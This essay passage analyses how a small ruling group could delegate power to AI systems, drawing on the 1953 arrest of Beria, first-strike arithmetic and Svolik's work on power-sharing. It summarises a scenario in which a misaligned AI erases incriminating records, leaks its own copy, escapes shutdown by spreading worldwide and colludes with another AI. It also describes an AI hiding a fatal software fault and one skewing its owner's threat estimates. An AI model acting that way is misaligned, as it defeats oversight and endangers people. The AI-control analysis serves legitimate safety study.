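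The planner could instead withhold information so that the AI can never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and let it treat only one person in six. The best case is then a gain of 1/6 and the worst a loss of 1/18. The weighted result is a gain of 1/36, so the AI is worth using even though nobody knows whether it is aligned with the planner. When treatment probably won't help a group, the best restrictions let the AI learn who would certainly benefit but not who would certainly be harmed.

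Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious planner should rely on the AI first where existing knowledge puts the chance of success closest to 50%. If the treatment helps 44% of young adults, 70% of the middle-aged and 10% of the old, the planner should start with the young adults. As the planner becomes more willing to accept risk, it should add the middle-aged and then the old.

The ten could use the same approach for tax inspections. They could set the number of inspections in each industry, let the AI choose the firms, and keep it from learning facts that would mainly help it do damage, such as which firms supply the power grid. They could begin with industries where their own inspectors do little better than guessing. A hostile AI could waste the inspections on honest firms, but it couldn't shut down an industry by inspecting everyone in it.

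Inspections only work if someone can count them without relying on the AI. They also don't suit decisions that arise only once, such as whether to fire on a crowd or start training a more powerful successor. A patient ruler could leave those decisions to people.

A harder problem is that Fudenberg and Liang add up the harm from separate groups of patients, whereas a hostile AI that handled taxes, police patrols and electricity could use all three together. The ten might hand over each task for good reasons, after careful trials and under strict quotas, until the AI handled nearly everything. By then they would need the almost perfect alignment that Herrmann and colleagues require for delegating everything, though no single task had needed it.

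## Rivals inside the ruling group: Moscow in 1953 and an AI scenario

A single ruler can hand over work to AI systems one task at a time if he is patient, but ten rulers have to agree on each step, and each may fear what the others will do with the systems in the meantime. The Soviet leaders who took over when Joseph Stalin died in March 1953 had the same problem with older instruments of power. Within four months they arrested one of their own, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the security police and the nuclear weapons programme.

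### The arrest of Beria

Stalin had put Beria in charge of the atomic bomb committee two weeks after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. By 1951 the programme occupied more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). After Stalin's death Beria also headed the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which had its own troops, informers and archives. He sat on the Presidium, the small committee that ran the country, with the premier, Georgy Malenkov, and with Nikita Khrushchev, who then had little formal authority.

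Beria tried hard to be liked. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a study of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, describes how he freed Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's wife, suggested building country houses for the leaders, and telephoned Khrushchev if a day passed without a call. He banned torture and reopened notorious cases. His colleagues favored similar policies, but they feared his police. He had access to files on what they had done under Stalin, and they suspected him of bugging them. Malenkov and Khrushchev avoided talking at Malenkov's home for fear of microphones, although they later learned that nobody had been eavesdropping.

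The bomb added to the fear of Beria. Holloway has written that there was some anxiety that Beria might use an atomic bomb in a coup, or threaten to. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, was shocked to learn that Beria's staff had kept the work from Malenkov until Beria's arrest. In July Malenkov told the Central Committee, the larger party body to which the Presidium formally answered, that Beria had ordered preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test on his own authority. In the Central Committee minutes published as *Beria is Condemned* (1953), an official describes searching Beria's safes for the papers of what seems to have been the atomic directorate.

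There is some reason to doubt Malenkov's accusation about the test, because he was justifying an arrest he had already made. The Central Committee's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings* (1953) records that the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, sat on Beria's atomic committee, so at least one other leader was in a position to know about the programme. According to Military Review's *Thermonuclear summer of 53*, a popular account, a senior official had already proposed in 1950 to hold the test in 1952. Malenkov soon boasted about the weapon, announcing in a speech in August, before the test on the 12th, that the United States no longer had a monopoly of the hydrogen bomb. *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union, A. Gascoigne* (1953) lists this first among the speech's items of news.

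Beria's colleagues did not think they could simply vote him out. Khrushchev wrote that as soon as they raised the question, "Beria could order his guards to arrest us". A few of them plotted in private and hid army officers near the room where the Presidium met on 26 June. Marshal Georgy Zhukov had arranged a military exercise that took the commander of the Moscow garrison, a supporter of Beria, out of the city. The officers seized Beria, replaced the Kremlin guards, stationed two tank divisions in the capital and held him in an underground bunker where he could not reach his police. A special court condemned him to death. The participants later contradicted one another about who had proposed the arrest and who gave the signal.

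No reliable evidence shows that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later called the idea of a coup foolishness but said of Beria, "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk." Britain's Commonwealth Relations Office (1953) thought most of the charges against Beria were unreal or easy to twist either way, but it was inclined to believe that he had used his police against the other leaders.

### Why it pays to move first

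Molotov's reasoning can be sound even for somebody who wants no more power than he has. Suppose that two members of a group can each try to remove the other, and that whoever moves first succeeds with probability *q*. A member who moves first keeps his place with probability *q*. If he waits, and the other moves with probability *r*, he keeps it with probability 1 − rq. Moving first is therefore the better choice when

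r > 1 ÷ q − 1

If ruling alone is worth *W* times as much as sharing power, the condition becomes r > 1 ÷ q − W. The table shows how strongly a member has to suspect the other before he should strike.

| Chance that the first move succeeds | Suspicion needed if the winner only keeps his place | Suspicion needed if ruling alone is worth a fifth more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never worth it | 80% |
| 70% | 43% | 23% |
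| 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 11% | None |

A weapon or police force that can settle a struggle in one night raises *q*, so a small suspicion is enough reason to move first. Each member's suspicion also increases the other's, because each knows that the other is doing the same calculation. The model leaves out the possibility that both move at once, and it treats removal as a total loss, as it was for Beria.

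His removal did not make the survivors safe for long. They weakened the security police and put it under a committee that answered to the party, but Malenkov, Molotov and Zhukov each fell from power in the following years, as the Cold War International History Project recounts. The security police still played a decisive part in removing Khrushchev in 1964.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to people close to them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts 316 authoritarian leaders who left office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 (68%) of the 303 for whom the cause is clear. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16.

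Svolik's figures leave out leaders who died naturally, as Stalin did, or who left through a vote or hereditary succession, so they don't show that insiders bring down two-thirds of all dictators. He also counts soldiers and officials as insiders, along with fellow leaders, so the 205 include rulers deposed by their palace guards as well as those deposed by fellow leaders.

Svolik explains the pattern by two features of dictatorship. No independent authority can enforce agreements among the people in charge, and violence is always available to settle disputes. A court can make company directors pay if they cheat one another, but when ten people control the courts, a member who breaks a promise has to fear only the other nine. At the July meeting Khrushchev told the Central Committee that "a treaty has force if it is reinforced with cannons". He was talking about Germany, but the Soviet leaders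 had just treated their own party constitution the same way. It required a two-thirds vote to expel a member of the Central Committee and allowed the accused to attend, but Beria's colleagues kept him in the bunker throughout.

Allies can threaten to overthrow a member who takes too much, but they may let a series of small thefts pass. Suppose that a rebellion would succeed nine times out of ten and that a failed rebel loses everything. If the strongest member takes 5% of each ally's power, an ally who accepts this keeps 95%, while one who rebels keeps 90% on average. He accepts, the strongest member grows stronger, and the next rebellion is less likely to succeed. After fourteen such thefts, each ally has lost about half of his power. An ally who foresaw all fourteen should have rebelled at the start, but he would have needed to persuade others to risk their lives over a 5% loss.

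Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Stalin went from contested to established, and so did Mao, who listened to other leaders before 1958 and overrode them later. A failed rebellion can speed up the shift to established autocrat. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that leaders tend to concentrate power rapidly after surviving a coup attempt.

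AI could make promises within a ruling group even less reliable. Most dictators need allies because they don't control enough soldiers, money and officials to rule alone. If one of the ten had AI systems that could police the country by themselves, he would lose little by breaking his word to the other nine.

### Factions as racing teams

Members of a group with no outside competitors can therefore still race each other. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, members who expect the winner to shoot them would have an enmity close to the maximum of 1. Under the assumptions used earlier for the merger of AI companies, two such factions would face a 50% risk of disaster, and ten members racing separately would face 90%. If their enmity were only 0.1, even ten factions would take full precautions.

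In this race, each faction would want its own AI system, because whoever updated a shared one could make it loyal to himself. Each would let its system act without asking permission, since a coup could be over before the faction's leaders finished meeting. A faction that found a fault in its system would be tempted to hide it, because the others might exploit it or insist on a shutdown. Each would also put off any test that required taking its system offline, because the faction would be unprotected during the test.

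The factions would learn about one another mainly from their own AI systems, so a misaligned system could provoke one member into attacking the others. If a first move succeeds nine times out of ten, a member should strike once he thinks the chance that the others are plotting is above 11%. His AI could push him past that point by raising his estimate from 8% to 12%, and he would have few other sources to check it against.

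Removing a rival would also be harder. Once Beria was in the bunker, his police made no attempt to rescue him. An AI system trained to serve one member might keep following his last instructions after his arrest, or he might have told it in advance what to do if he disappeared. The rest of the group would then have lost control of a system that no one could call off, even though it was doing what he had asked.

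The Soviet case supports the logic of moving first much better than it supports the idea of an internal race. The Soviet Union was hurrying to catch up with the United States. Stalin turned the bomb into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the Americans tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952. Beria may have kept his work secret mainly because of foreign spies. If competition with his colleagues had set the pace, his arrest should have slowed the programme, but the hydrogen bomb test went ahead less than seven weeks later. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a bomb has no aims and cannot play one leader off against another.

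### When rival AIs judge one another

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how rivalry might work when the instruments have their own aims. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, and its misaligned model Agent-4 tries to avoid being shut down.

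The race causes harm early. NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. The model had identified the danger but did not report it. Elaris has avoided using reasoning that people can't read, because such reasoning hides misbehaviour. But when Elaris falls behind, it adopts this form of reasoning, with training methods meant to make it safe.

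By September 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real aims. Agent-4 works on the company's computer security, and it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China that copy secretly allies with the leading Chinese model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. In October the memo about Agent-4 leaks, as in *AI 2027*, and NeuroMorph merges into Elaris.

The president then orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The Department of Energy gives each model the complete records of both and isolates the copies doing the tests. In a week they devise and run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 is honest and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists cannot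 settle the matter. The government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down. In China, researchers who rely on Deep-1 lean towards the opposite conclusion.

The shutdown comes too late because Agent-4 has already copied itself to computers around the world. In November it publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and some put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues.

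Agent-4 and the Chinese model, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 would get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts because it sees no better choice. The other two tell their governments only about a treaty to limit AI. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space, and by the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips. Humanity survives and prospers on Earth but loses three-quarters of outer space. The author acknowledges in a note that the deal could also have broken down and led to war, and chose the peaceful branch partly because it was easier to model.

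Consensus-1 is the independent authority that Svolik says dictatorships lack. It can make promises binding only because nobody can overrule it, including the governments that agreed to build it. Ten rulers who distrusted one another might be tempted by a similar enforcer, but to be safe from one another they would have to give up control to it and trust whoever designed it.

The scenario is about companies and countries, so it probably understates the difficulty for ten rulers. In it, a president could order both OpenBrain and Elaris to hand over their records. If two factions of the ten owned the two systems, nobody would have authority over both, and the owner of Agent-4 might well refuse the test or dispute the result.

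### What rivals can catch

Rivalry also helps the humans in this story. Washington could switch off its best system because it had another nearly as good. Agent-4 could win over only the governments that had no alternative. If OpenBrain had been the only American developer, nobody would have had a comparable system to examine or replace Agent-4.

In a real case, the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Beria's arrest can also be read as a success for rivalry. His colleagues stopped one man from holding both the secret police and the nuclear programme, and they could do it only because there was a second armed force he did not command.

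Two separately built AI systems could usefully warn the ten about each other. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, so there is a 19% chance that at least one is. Suppose also that an aligned system would notice a misaligned one half the time and would never make a false accusation, while a misaligned one would keep quiet. If neither accuses the other, the chance that at least one is misaligned falls from 19% to about 11%. If the two were copies of one model, and so either both aligned or both misaligned, the ten would learn nothing from their silence.

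If one system accused the other, the humans would know that at least one was wrong or dishonest, even if they could not tell which. A secure monopolist could then switch both off and use an older model while it investigated. In the scenario, Washington could not easily do that because it was racing China. Two factions of the ten would find it just as hard, because each would be giving up its protection against the other.

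The systems might also make a deal, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 did, instead of reporting one another. Each had something to offer the other, and the humans watching them missed the deal. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also cooperated, although most of them were copies of one model. Separate companies, hardware and training would make collusion harder, but two misaligned systems could still share an interest in weakening human oversight.

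### When rivalry is a check and when it is a race

If all ten members use a single system and can read one another's conversations with it, as the committee in *AI 2027* does, no faction can gain an advantage by building a better one. Sharing the conversations would address Malenkov's complaint in 1953 that "comrades are unsure of who is listening to whom". The members would still compete over who trains the system and writes its instructions. They would also have no second system to report its faults.

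Joint authorisation, a rule that important commands need the consent of several members, can limit that competition. The number of votes should depend on the command. Requiring eight of the ten members to approve any change to the system's goals, or any use of it against a member, would make a coup difficult. Stopping the system should take fewer votes, because a group that needs near-unanimity may be unable to act on a warning. But if one vote is enough, a member could stop the system to gain an advantage.

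Suppose each member, independently of the others, has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to stop the system for tactical reasons, and a 60% chance of recognising a real fault.

| Votes needed to stop the system | Chance of a tactical stop in a year | Chance of stopping for a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |
| 6 | Almost 0% | 63% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 0.6% |

Three votes work well in this example, but the members are unlikely to judge independently. If they all rely on one AI for information, it could mislead them all. The lock also has to be outside any one member's control. The Presidium had a voting rule in 1953, but its members thought that using it would get them arrested. The ten would need commands to fail without enough approvals, perhaps through hardware that several members hold in separate places. If an AI system maintained that hardware, they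 would be trusting that AI to maintain its own lock.

Separate AI systems are useful when they do different jobs. One might run the police and another inspect it, with a different team training each. A disagreement between the systems then produces a warning, and neither team has a force it could use to take over the country. If each faction instead has its own complete system with police, weapons and surveillance, a fault in one gives the other faction a reason to attack. The division of jobs would be hard to maintain, because a member of the ruling group who controlled the inspector would gain a great deal from giving it some police powers.

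If no single AI system could seize the whole state, a member who struck first would gain less and succeed less often, so members would need to be far more suspicious of one another to risk it. Mild treatment of losers also helps. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of success, suppose that failed plotters lose everything but members who lose without having plotted keep half of what they had. The suspicion needed to justify striking first doubles, from 11% to 22%. If they keep nine-tenths, striking first is never worthwhile. After Beria's execution, the Soviet leaders began to treat losers more mildly. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Khrushchev retired on a pension. But somebody has to enforce a promise of mild treatment, and a member with an unbeatable AI system could break it whenever he liked.

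### Ruling groups that lasted

Some groups have shared power for decades. The Institutional Revolutionary Party governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000, and a four-man junta remained in place in Chile from 1973 to 1990, although Augusto Pinochet dominated the regime. Svolik attributes China's orderly changes of leader after Deng Xiaoping's reforms to regular meetings and formal rules. Meetings let members learn what the others are doing, so fewer misunderstandings turn into fights, and formal rules make it obvious when a leader breaks them. Boix and Svolik (2009) likewise argue that councils and politburos make dictatorships more stable.

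It is harder to say how much of the stability comes from the rules. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2017) argues that single-party regimes outlast military ones because parties make promises to share power more believable. The political scientist Barbara Geddes instead attributes the difference to generals, some of whom see their time in government as temporary and want above all to keep the army united. China's Politburo Standing Committee did not stop Mao from overriding his colleagues. Shih points out that results vary widely even within a single regime, from decades of stability to frequent purges and coups.

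The ten could copy the regular meetings, written rules and open records, but they would find it harder to copy the dependence on others that made leaders follow those rules. A Mexican president needed the party's governors and union leaders, and a Chinese leader needed officials and generals who had careers and followers of their own. Any of the ten who gained sole control of an AI system would no longer need the other nine.
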